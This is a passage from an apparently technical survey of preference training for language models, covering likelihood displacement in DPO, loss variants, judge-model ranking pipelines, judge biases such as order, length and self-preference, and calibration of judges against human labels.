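With 100 test requests, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero. The cue may consist of many small features that no single correction removes, or false rejections may have caused most of the failures. The length test was also fairly weak, because the answers in each pair can differ in length even when the two sets have the same average length.

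### Human-written and self-written refusals

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two ways of writing the chosen answer for safety pairs while building Index-1.9B-Chat, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. In the first, a person wrote the chosen answer, a refusal, and the rejected answer was the SFT model's ordinary reply. In the second, the SFT model wrote the chosen refusal, which the researchers got by using a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the user's question).

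Training on the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and lose abilities it already had (catastrophic forgetting). Training on the model's own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects, so the team adopted that version. The report gives no figures for the comparison.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives the tokens of a human refusal an average log-probability of −3, the refusal's perplexity is about 20. If the average for its own refusal is −0.8, the perplexity is about 2.2. Raising the probability of a very unlikely text takes larger changes to the model's parameters, which it also uses to answer harmless questions.

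The example pair in their appendix suggests another cause. The human-written refusal is a general apology, while the model's own refusal mentions the request it is declining. A model that learns the general apology could give it in reply to any question. Specific human-written refusals might have caused fewer problems, but the team doesn't report trying them.

### Likelihood displacement step by step

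An unlikely gold answer can also become less likely during training, in the following way:

1. The model gives the gold answer a low probability because someone else wrote it. The sample has a much higher probability because the model generated it.
2. The two answers share a prompt, a topic and many words, and the model computes both probabilities with the same parameters. When DPO pushes the sample down, it therefore also pulls the gold answer down.
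3. If this pull is stronger than DPO's upward push on the gold answer, the gold answer loses probability. The loss still falls as long as the sample loses more.

In this invented example, both answers are 20 tokens long and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | −60 | −66 | −0.6 |
| Sample | −20 | −41 | −2.1 |

The difference between the rewards is 1.5, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.201. But the gold answer is now about 400 times less likely than before, and both answers have lost probability to answers outside the pair.

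A small fall isn't necessarily a sign of trouble. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument by Rafailov and others that starts from chosen answers distributed like the reference model's own. For such answers, the average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

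A divergence is never negative, so any change to the model lowers this average or leaves it the same. The condition holds only roughly for gold answers, even after SFT has made the reference model imitate them. Where the probability goes matters more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

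### Pairs that are too similar

Razin and colleagues produced catastrophic displacement in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to output a single token agreeing or disagreeing with it. After one epoch of SFT, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

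| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no", but also of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

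When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen word. When their meanings were close, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

This happens because the model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector with the model's internal state. Training on "No" over "Never" shifts the internal state in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. Suppose the vectors have just two numbers, one for agreement and one for how ordinary the word is as a reply. Let No be (−1, 1), Never (−1.5, −0.5) and Yes (1, 1). No minus Never is (0.5, 1.5), because both words are negative and most of the disagreement cancels. A shift in that direction raises Yes's score by 2 for every 1 it adds to No's. Training also adjusts No's own vector in a way that raises No's score, so whether Yes gains more than No overall depends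 on which effect is larger.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. The researchers divided UltraFeedback into groups of 512 pairs by score and trained on each group separately. The chosen answers gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups and lost more of it as the group's score rose.

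Edit distance, a count of the changes that turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement in this test. An earlier paper, *Smaug* (2024), found displacement especially in datasets with a low edit distance. Both papers link displacement to similar answers, but they differ on how to measure similarity. *Smaug* also reports that its modified loss, DPO-Positive, helped on datasets with a high edit distance, which suggests that edit distance does not account for all of the problem.

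In the most practical of these experiments, Razin and colleagues used the model they were training to sample two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model ranked refusals above other replies, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The researchers trained the models only to refuse, so a competing aim of keeping them helpful can't explain the drops.

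The same model wrote both answers in every pair, so a common writer does not prevent displacement. DPO did raise the probability of the chosen answers on another set of pairs, that many models had written and people had labelled. Self-generated pairs still worked best in *More is Less*, perhaps because Wang and colleagues had a reward model choose the best and worst of several samples. Those answers probably differed more clearly than two similar refusals. Training risks displacement when the two answers are very similar, but the writer is easy to recognise when they are very different, which may be why intermediate separability gave the safest models.

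### Rejected answers that are too improbable

Ren and Sutherland describe another way for a chosen answer to lose probability, which they call the squeezing effect. Lowering the score of one token raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so most of the increase goes to the token that was already most likely. The table shows one update of the same size on an invented set of four tokens.

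| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Rejecting the improbable token D nearly halves the probability of B, which may be the token in the gold answer. Rejecting A, the model's most probable token, makes B more likely.

To see whether this happens in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from existing preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked other texts, including rewordings of both answers. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and all the rewordings became less likely. The text made of the model's most likely token at each position became more likely, and its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The researchers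 link this to models that repeat the same phrases after preference training. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found a similar pattern in pairs of computer programs. DPO made both the chosen and rejected programs less likely, while SFT made the chosen ones more likely.

Gold-versus-sample pairs should suffer less from squeezing, because a sampled answer usually consists of tokens that are likely under the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why on-policy DPO often beats off-policy DPO. But this protection weakens during training. In the example above, the sample's log-probability has already dropped from −20 to −41, so any further push acts on an improbable text. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that accept images, describes a related problem with rejected answers that are too easy to tell from the chosen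 ones. The loss on these pairs is small, but DPO's weighting doesn't always reduce the downward push enough. Drawing new samples between rounds helps because it replaces rejected answers that have become improbable.

For off-policy pairs, Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against an ordinary SFT model before DPO, and 69% after both models had four epochs of DPO. With Claude 3 as the judge, its win rate rose from 47% to 60%. The method is less useful when the rejected answers are freshly sampled from the model, since it already gives them a high probability.

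### Changes to the loss

A common remedy for displacement is to add an SFT term for the chosen answer, as CPO does, with a weight $\alpha$. DPO-Positive instead adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen answer's implicit reward is negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r(y_w))\big)$$

With $\lambda = 5$, this has the same effect as TPAW's rule of multiplying a negative gold reward by six. *Rethinking DPO* proposes a third option, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which replaces the current probability of the rejected answer with a weighted average of its current and original probabilities. With equal weights, this average cannot fall below half the original probability, so lowering the rejected answer's probability soon stops reducing the loss. After that, only raising the chosen answer's probability reduces it.

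The worked example shows how each loss responds when the gold answer falls from −60 to −66 and the sample from −20 to −41.

| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| DPO with an SFT term, summed over tokens, α = 1 | 60.69 | 66.20 |
| DPO with an SFT term, averaged over tokens, α = 1 | 3.69 | 3.50 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.69 | 1.70 |
| BDPO with equal weights | 0.69 | 0.99 |

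Any loss that rises here discourages the displacement. The SFT term rises enough if it is summed over the answer's tokens, but averaging it makes it too weak in this case. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, however, the summed term pulls the gold answer up at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, so training turns mostly into SFT. DPO-Positive stops the gold answer's log-probability from falling but doesn't require it to rise. If it stayed at −60 while the sample's fell to −41, the loss would be only 0.12.

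*Rethinking DPO* compared the four losses on Qwen2.5 models, with a single run for each result.

| | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO was the only method to beat DPO in every column, but the margins are small for single runs, and its inventors ran the tests. These results also suggest that likelihood displacement often does little harm on ordinary benchmarks. It did a lot of harm in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, where adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did.

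Other methods reduce the downward push on the rejected answer. *MaPPO* does this using prior knowledge about the answers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where downward updates make errors grow fastest. To reduce the effect, it uses an existing optimisation method that steers training away from sharp curvature.

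### Changes to the data

None of these losses removes cues to the writer, so a developer should also test how easy the writer is to guess. A classifier that separates gold answers from samples could be detecting quality, but ties from a blind audit offer a way around this:

1. Train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression on word counts, to pick the gold answer in ordinary pairs.
2. Test it on about 200 pairs that evaluators judged equally good, with prompts that the classifier has not seen.
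3. Compare its accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

The answers in the test pairs are equally good, so accuracy above 50% must come mainly from the writers' habits. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so 60% accuracy is a fairly clear warning. The words with the largest weights show which habits distinguish the writers. The experiments don't establish a safe level of accuracy, so the test is most useful for comparing versions of a dataset.

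**Length matching** is the simplest correction. A developer with several samples per prompt can reject the one closest in length to the gold answer. This matches lengths within each pair, not just on average. The evidence that this removes harmful cues is poor, given the change from 51% to 49% in *More is Less*, but it may still help against displacement. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high CHES scores often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one, so a model that writes longer answers than its demonstrators is more likely to produce such pairs.

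**Rewriting the gold answers** in the model's own style deals with more cues at once. The developer gives the SFT model the prompt and the gold answer, asks it to restate the answer in its own words, and uses the result as the chosen answer. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' work on refusals, but their model wrote new refusals instead of rewording human ones, so the work doesn't show whether rewriting preserves a gold answer's strengths. A model that can't solve a problem may introduce an error when it restates the solution. Rewriting also makes the chosen and rejected answers more alike, which increases the risk of displacement if they differ in little else. Developers who use this method should check the rewritten answers and track the log-probability of the chosen answers during training.

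**Self-generated chosen answers** have the best evidence, from the safety tests in *More is Less* and the refusals at Bilibili. The model writes both answers in each pair, so the chosen one is already fairly likely under that model. But this method needs a way to pick the better sample, and the samples must differ enough in quality for the choice to be meaningful. If none of the model's samples for a prompt is correct, the best of them is still wrong, and the gold answer may be the only good one available.

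## Ranking K completions with a model as judge

When a task has no checkable answers, developers usually have another language model pick out the better samples.

### AI feedback since 2022

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote a list of principles, drew some at random for each pair of answers, and had a language model choose the answer that followed them better. Training on such labels became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared it with human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). To make the labels more accurate, they had the judge reason step by step before its verdict and showed it each pair in both orders.

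*Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this more careful labelling helps. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each method and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of the untrained base model. With labels in the style of *Constitutional AI*, the trained model won 83% of comparisons on harmlessness, 87% on helpfulness and 79% on summaries. With the later method, it won 88%, 90% and 85%. The two methods differed only in how they labelled the pairs, so the researchers attribute the gain to less noise in the labels.

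*UltraFeedback*, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues released in 2023, applied AI feedback on a larger scale. A language model scored answers from many different models, so those answers are off-policy for a developer who trains on the dataset today. The two recent recipes below also score answers with a model, but they take some or all of the answers from the model being trained.

### The pipeline

1. Sample K completions for each prompt, at a temperature high enough to make them differ.
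2. Write instructions for the judge, with the criteria, the scale and the format of the verdict.
3. Run the judge on the completions.
4. Combine its verdicts into a score or rank for each completion.
5. Turn the ranking into pairs, by a rule that fixes which ranks to compare.

Even short instructions to the judge affect the labels. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a family of openly developed Japanese models, prints its judge instructions in full. The judge has to rate usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity with a single number from 1 to 10. It writes a short justification before the number, so the justification can influence the rating.

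The LLM-jp-4 models can reason at low, medium or high effort before they answer, and the judge reads this reasoning too. According to the judge's prompt, ratings should not be lowered because the reasoning is short, but should be lowered if the text repeats itself. Without the first instruction, the judge might rate samples with long reasoning higher even when the final answers were equally good.

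### Scores, pairs and lists

A judge can score each of the K completions alone, which takes K calls. It can also compare every pair, which takes K(K − 1)/2 calls, or twice as many if it sees each pair in both orders. Or it can rank the whole list in one call.

The next table shows the cost for K = 8, assuming 500 tokens for the question and instructions, 400 tokens for each answer, and 50,000 prompts. The prices come from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which lists April 2026 prices of $0.15 per million input tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and $5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

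| Format | Calls per prompt | Input tokens per prompt | Cost with gpt-oss-120b | Cost with Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | 8 | 7,200 | $54 | $1,800 |
| Compare pairs, one order | 28 | 36,400 | $273 | $9,100 |
| Compare pairs, both orders | 56 | 72,800 | $546 | $18,200 |
| Rank the list | 1 | 3,700 | $28 | $925 |

These figures exclude the judge's output. A 200-token justification in each call would add 11,200 output tokens per prompt to the format that makes 56 calls, but only 200 to the format that makes one.

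In the jacket example, a judge that scores answers one at a time might give D a 9, C an 8, B a 6 and A a 2. The order of the answers can't affect these scores, because the judge never reads two answers together. But a ten-point scale is coarse, and good answers tend to get similar high scores. If C and D both got a 9, the scores would no longer show that D is better.

Pairwise comparison is better at finding such differences. With C and D side by side, the judge can detect that only D includes a check of its result. Comparing every pair of the four answers takes six comparisons, or 12 if each pair is judged in both orders.

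Ranking the whole list takes little compute and always gives a complete order, such as D, C, B, A. However, the judge must compare all the answers at once, and an answer's position in the list can influence its rank. A developer can shuffle the list, run the judge again and average the ranks. If a second run gave C, D, B, A, then C and D would tie at 1.5, which suggests that the judge can't reliably tell which is better.

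### From pairwise wins to a ranking

The simplest way to combine comparisons is to count wins. If the judge orders all six pairs in the jacket example correctly, D has three wins, C two, B one and A none.

Now suppose the judge picks D over C and C over B, but B over D, perhaps because B spells out its algebra. These verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three. B, C and D also each beat A, which gives them two wins apiece. Counting wins still places A last but can't order the other three.

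Cycles appear even when a judge is fairly accurate. If it gets each comparison wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the chance that three answers form a cycle is

$$(1-e)^2 e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

The first term covers a single error, on the pair furthest apart, and the second covers errors on both neighbouring pairs. At an error rate of 20%, a group of three has a 16% chance of being cyclic, so about nine of the 56 groups among eight completions would be cyclic. Real judges make more errors on close pairs than on distant ones, which produces fewer cycles at the same overall error rate.

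A cycle can disappear when the judge compares each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge preferred B to D only when B came second. If the developer gives each half a win, D has 2.5 wins, C has 2, B has 1.5 and A has none. If the cycle remains, the three answers are probably too close in quality for this judge to rank. The developer can then treat them as tied and use only the pairs that include A.

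Another option is to fit the Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts. This gives the same order as counting wins when every pair has been compared the same number of times, so it is more useful when some comparisons are missing. The fitted reward of an answer that never wins, like A, would go to minus infinity without a small penalty on rewards of large magnitude.

A developer can find the best and worst of eight answers with ten comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The judge first compares the answers in four pairs. Three more comparisons among the winners find the best answer, and three among the losers find the worst. This works only if the verdicts are consistent, since a single error can eliminate the best answer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proposes a more careful way to reduce the number of comparisons, choosing each one to reduce uncertainty about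 which answers belong at the top.

### The recipes of LLM-jp-4 and TeleChat2.5

Both recipes score answers one at a time. LLM-jp-4 dates from October 2026. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes TeleChat2.5, an earlier pair of Chinese models with 35 and 115 billion parameters.

| | LLM-jp-4 | TeleChat2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | Four from the SFT model | One from each of several outside models, plus several from its own latest models |
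| Temperature | 1.0 | 0 for outside models, high for its own |
| Judge's scale | 1 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Chosen answer | Highest score, above 6 | Highest score, at least 8 |
| Rejected answer | Lowest score | Only from its own models |
| Minimum gap | 2 points | 2 points |
| Length limit | Ratio of at most 1.5 | None given |
| Pairs | 154,561 for the 8B model, 144,131 for the 32B model | 98,273 |

LLM-jp-4 uses gpt-oss-120b as its judge partly for legal reasons. The team wanted anyone to be able to reuse its models and data, so it ruled out GPT, Claude and Llama models, whose terms restrict, or may restrict, training on their outputs. For safety prompts, the judge scores answers from 1 to 5, and an otherwise good answer with any violation scores only 1 or 2. The chosen answer to a safety prompt must score above 3 and at least one point higher than the rejected answer.

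The number of pairs from a given source often falls as reasoning effort rises. One set of school mathematics problems produced 2,251 pairs for the 8B model at low effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. This is probably because more reasoning more often makes all four answers correct, so that no two scores differ by two points. Most pairs therefore come from cases where the model is still inconsistent.

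TeleChat2.5 sets aside a tenth of its SFT prompts for preference training. Its judge rates answers on usefulness, adherence to instructions, integrity and accuracy. If several answers tie for the top score, one from a TeleChat model becomes the chosen answer, which keeps more of the chosen text on-policy. Each prompt can supply up to four pairs. The team repeats the process for three rounds, sampling from the latest models each time.

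TeleChat2.5 takes rejected answers only from its own models, so it trains on mistakes it really makes. But the chosen answer can come from an outside model. If outside models often get the top score, the model can learn to recognise an answer's source, as it can with gold-versus-sample pairs. LLM-jp-4 avoids this problem because the same model writes all the answers.

In the jacket example, the filters determine which pairs the prompt yields. The scores are 9, 8, 6 and 2, so LLM-jp-4's rules select D over A. That pair passes both score tests, but the length limit removes it because D is more than three times as long as A, so the prompt yields no pairs. TeleChat2.5 would normally check a mathematical answer by rule. If it used the judge's scores here, it would keep D over A and D over B but drop D over C, where the gap is only one point.

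The LLM-jp-4 report evaluates only the finished models, not a version from before DPO, so it can't show how much the judged pairs contributed.

### Order effects

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons that human experts had already made and 350 harder JudgeBench pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The table shows eight of the judges. Order bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50% when the judge compares every pair in both orders.

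| Judge | Order bias, in points | Agreement with experts on MT-Bench | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.7 | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 81.0% | 64.5% |

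Newer and more expensive judges usually have less order bias, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4. Repeating a judgment in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for consistency with their own earlier verdicts, even though Gemini 2.5 Flash has an order bias of 12.5 points.

Even the direction of a model's order bias can change between datasets. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a dataset of summaries, the same model's choice depended on the order in 329 pairs, and in 273 of those it chose the second answer in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on the order in 908 pairs, and it chose the second answer in both orders in 794 of them, although Norman and colleagues measured an order bias of only 4.1 points for it on MT-Bench. A developer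 therefore can't correct order effects by subtracting a fixed amount measured on another task.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, uses this rule for all its comparisons. The rule also sets a minimum gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose C deserves an 8 and D a 9, but the judge adds 1.5 points to whichever answer comes second. D wins 10.5 to 8 when it comes second, and C wins 9.5 to 9 when it comes second, so the pair counts as a tie. D beats A in both orders because the gap between them is much larger than the bonus.

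### Preference for length

Early judges had a reputation for favouring long answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges they tested. But *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that, among 15 judges, cheap models strongly preferred longer answers, while frontier models had no length preference.

The two results are hard to reconcile for small judges, since Norman and colleagues also included cheap models. They used one set of instructions for every comparison, and different wording may bring out a preference for longer answers. A correlation near zero could also hide this preference if the longer answers in the test happened to be slightly worse and the two effects canceled out. It is safest to test the judge on the data in question. A developer can have a model pad 100 answers with repetition that adds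 no information, then compare the scores before and after.

LLM-jp-4's limit on length removes the most obvious cases, but it also removes pairs like D over A, in which the longer answer is better because it contains more. The remaining pairs can still favor longer answers. If every chosen answer were 40% longer than its rejected partner, all the pairs would pass, and DPO could still learn to write longer answers, so it is worth comparing the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers after filtering.

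### Preference for related text

Judges also tend to favour their own text. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), earlier research suggests that this may be part of a general preference for low-perplexity text. If so, a judge could also favour text from other models that write similarly.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with models trained on a judge's text. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then used SFT to train two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the resulting student models against one another.

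The leakage score compares the win rates that two judges, the student's own teacher and another teacher, give the same student. It is the percentage by which the own teacher's win rate exceeds the average of the two. If the average is 50%, a score of 20% means that the student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
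|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The researchers conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large leakage score comes from a pair of models that includes Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B show almost no leakage when paired with each other, perhaps because their styles or preferences are similar.

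Using a related judge instead of the teacher reduced the effect. In the comparison between GPT and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they came from a different series by the same company.

A judge evidently passes on much less of its style by labelling pairs than by writing the training answers. In a version closer to this section's pipeline, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the students on human-written answers, sampled two completions per prompt, and used the large models only to label the pairs for DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to a win rate of about 52.6% with one judge and 47.4% with the other.

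The judges could not reliably recognise their students' text when asked, so their preference for it probably did not come from recognising it. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing. In a later test, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising their format cut it to 9.8%.

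When one model writes all the completions, the judge can't favour one writer over another, but it can still favour the samples that most resemble its own writing. This could happen in LLM-jp-4, where gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the SFT answers and then judged samples from the model trained on them. The risk is more direct in TeleChat2.5 because its pool contains outside models. If the judge is related to one of them, that model's answers may be chosen too often. The simplest protection is a judge unrelated to any of the writers.

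### Confident errors on hard questions

A judge that can't solve a problem may not recognise a correct solution. In the jacket example, a judge that makes A's mistake would calculate €48, give A the highest score and mark the other three answers wrong, so every pair that includes A would be backwards.

The JudgeBench column above shows roughly how common this is. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in about 96% of pairs. Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet it agreed with experts on MT-Bench nearly as often as the best judges did. Norman and colleagues ranked it fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a test of general conversation is a poor guide to how well a model judges hard questions. LLM-jp-4's judge, gpt-oss-120b, came sixth on JudgeBench, which is good for its price, but it chose the wrong answer in about 15%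 of pairs.

Running the same judge several times and taking a majority vote does little to correct errors that the judge tends to repeat. A second judge from another company helps more, provided that it doesn't share those errors. The developer can then keep only the pairs on which both judges agree. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* checked its judge's scores by comparing GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 80 samples, and found only moderate agreement. For questions with a known answer, it is better to check the answer by rule or to show the judge a gold answer.

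### Noise on close pairs

Judges make more mistakes when two answers are nearly equal. Lin and colleagues tested this with a dataset of Reddit summaries in which human labellers had rated their confidence from 1 to 9. They had Llama 3.3 70B judge 500 pairs at each of four levels of confidence. It agreed with the human labels less often when the labellers were less confident.

This is a particular problem for pairs sampled from one model, which are often close in quality. Taking the highest and lowest of several scores makes it worse. Suppose four answers are equally good, and the judge's score for each varies around the right value with a standard deviation of one point. The gap between the highest and lowest scores will then average about 2.1 points. Before rounding, it would reach the two-point minimum gap used in LLM-jp-4 and TeleChat2.5 about half the time, and the resulting pairs would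 contain no information about quality.

Averaging four independent scores per answer halves the standard deviation, and the gap would then reach two points only about 2% of the time. The scores have to be independent for this to work, so they could come from different judges or differently worded instructions, for example. A judge at temperature 0 mostly repeats its first score. Wang and colleagues require a minimum gap because judges' scores are unstable, but by this calculation two points may not be enough if the scores are very noisy.

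Instead of discarding close pairs, Lin and colleagues leave them until last. Their method, Curriculum-RLAIF, trains a reward model in four equal stages:

1. **Contrastive pairs:** a model writes one answer with instructions to be good and another with instructions to be bad.
2. **Lower bridging pairs:** an ordinary sample is the chosen answer, and a deliberately bad one is the rejected answer.
3. **Upper bridging pairs:** a deliberately good answer is the chosen one, and an ordinary sample is the rejected one.
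4. **Random pairs:** a judge compares two ordinary samples.

Only the last stage needs a judge, because the instructions determine the label in the others. Like labels based on authorship, these labels can be wrong. When the researchers checked the bridging pairs with GPT-4o, the answer labelled worse ranked higher between 1% and 15% of the time, most often with their smallest model.

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the final win rates against the base model were 93% on harmlessness, 95% on helpfulness and 92% on summaries. Conventional RLAIF, with judged pairs only, reached 88%, 90% and 85%. The order of the stages seems to explain the improvement, because shuffling them reduced the win rates to 86%, 87% and 85%, and starting with the hardest pairs reduced them to 80%, 82% and 81%. These results come from reward models and reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether DPO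 would benefit from the same order.

### A different judge for evaluation

Preference training makes a model produce more of whatever the judge rewards, including what the judge rewards by mistake. If the same judge then evaluates the model, those mistakes count as improvements. Suppose a judge gives an extra half point to answers that end with a summary, and training raises the share of such answers from 20% to 100%. The average score rises by 0.4 points even if nobody finds the answers more useful, whereas a judge without that preference would show no gain.

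Li and colleagues measured 5.2% leakage after DPO, which gives a rough size for this effect, though the figure comes from one pair of judges and one small student model. Leakage of that size would be enough to make a draw look like a win by a few points, as large as many of the differences between methods in published comparisons.

Evaluating with a different model from the same company only partly solves the problem. LLM-jp-4's labels came from gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, judged the results. It gave the larger LLM-jp-4 model 7.82 out of 10 on the Japanese version of MT-Bench, against 7.33 for OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b. On Japanese tests with known answers, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.605 and 0.604. The larger lead in conversation may be real, since the tests measure different abilities. Preferences shared by the two OpenAI judges could also have contributed,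 although the same preferences might equally have helped gpt-oss-20b. An unrelated judge or a small human evaluation would help settle the question.

### Calibration with human labels

More verdicts from the same judge don't show whether it is biased. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* explains that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for how it is presented. If a judge prefers answers with bullet points, those answers may be better, or the judge may favor bullet points regardless of quality, and the verdicts would be the same either way. Separating the two requires an untested assumption or outside information, such as human labels.

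A sample of about 200 pairs is enough for a rough calibration:

1. Draw pairs from the dataset itself, covering each type of prompt and each size of score gap.
2. Have people choose the better answer without seeing the judge's scores.
3. Calculate how often people agree with the judge at each score gap.
4. Set the minimum gap where agreement becomes acceptable.

An invented result might look like this:

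| Score gap | Pairs | People agree with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 58% |
| 2 | 60 | 72% |
| 3 | 35 | 86% |
| 4 or more | 25 | 92% |

Keeping every pair would give labels that people agree with 71% of the time. Requiring a gap of at least two raises this to 80% but removes 40% of the pairs. Each row of the table has a standard error of about five or six points, which is precise enough for choosing between a minimum gap of one and three, but not for much finer decisions. People also make mistakes, so the correction for evaluator error in a blind audit applies here too.

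The same sample can correct for a known bias. The developer fits a logistic regression that predicts the human choice from the score gap and the difference in length. For example, the fitted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer might be

$$\sigma(0.5 \times \text{score gap} - 0.3 \times \text{extra length in hundreds of tokens})$$

When two answers are equally long, people prefer the one the judge scores three points higher 82% of the time. If that answer is 200 tokens longer, the figure drops to 71%. With the same extra length and a lead of only one point, it is 48%, so the judge's label is no better than chance and the pair should be dropped. Li and colleagues tested several remedies for a judge's preference for related models. An adjustment based on a held-out set worked best, lowering their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3. Telling the judge about the problem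 in its instructions didn't help, and the measure was 18.3.

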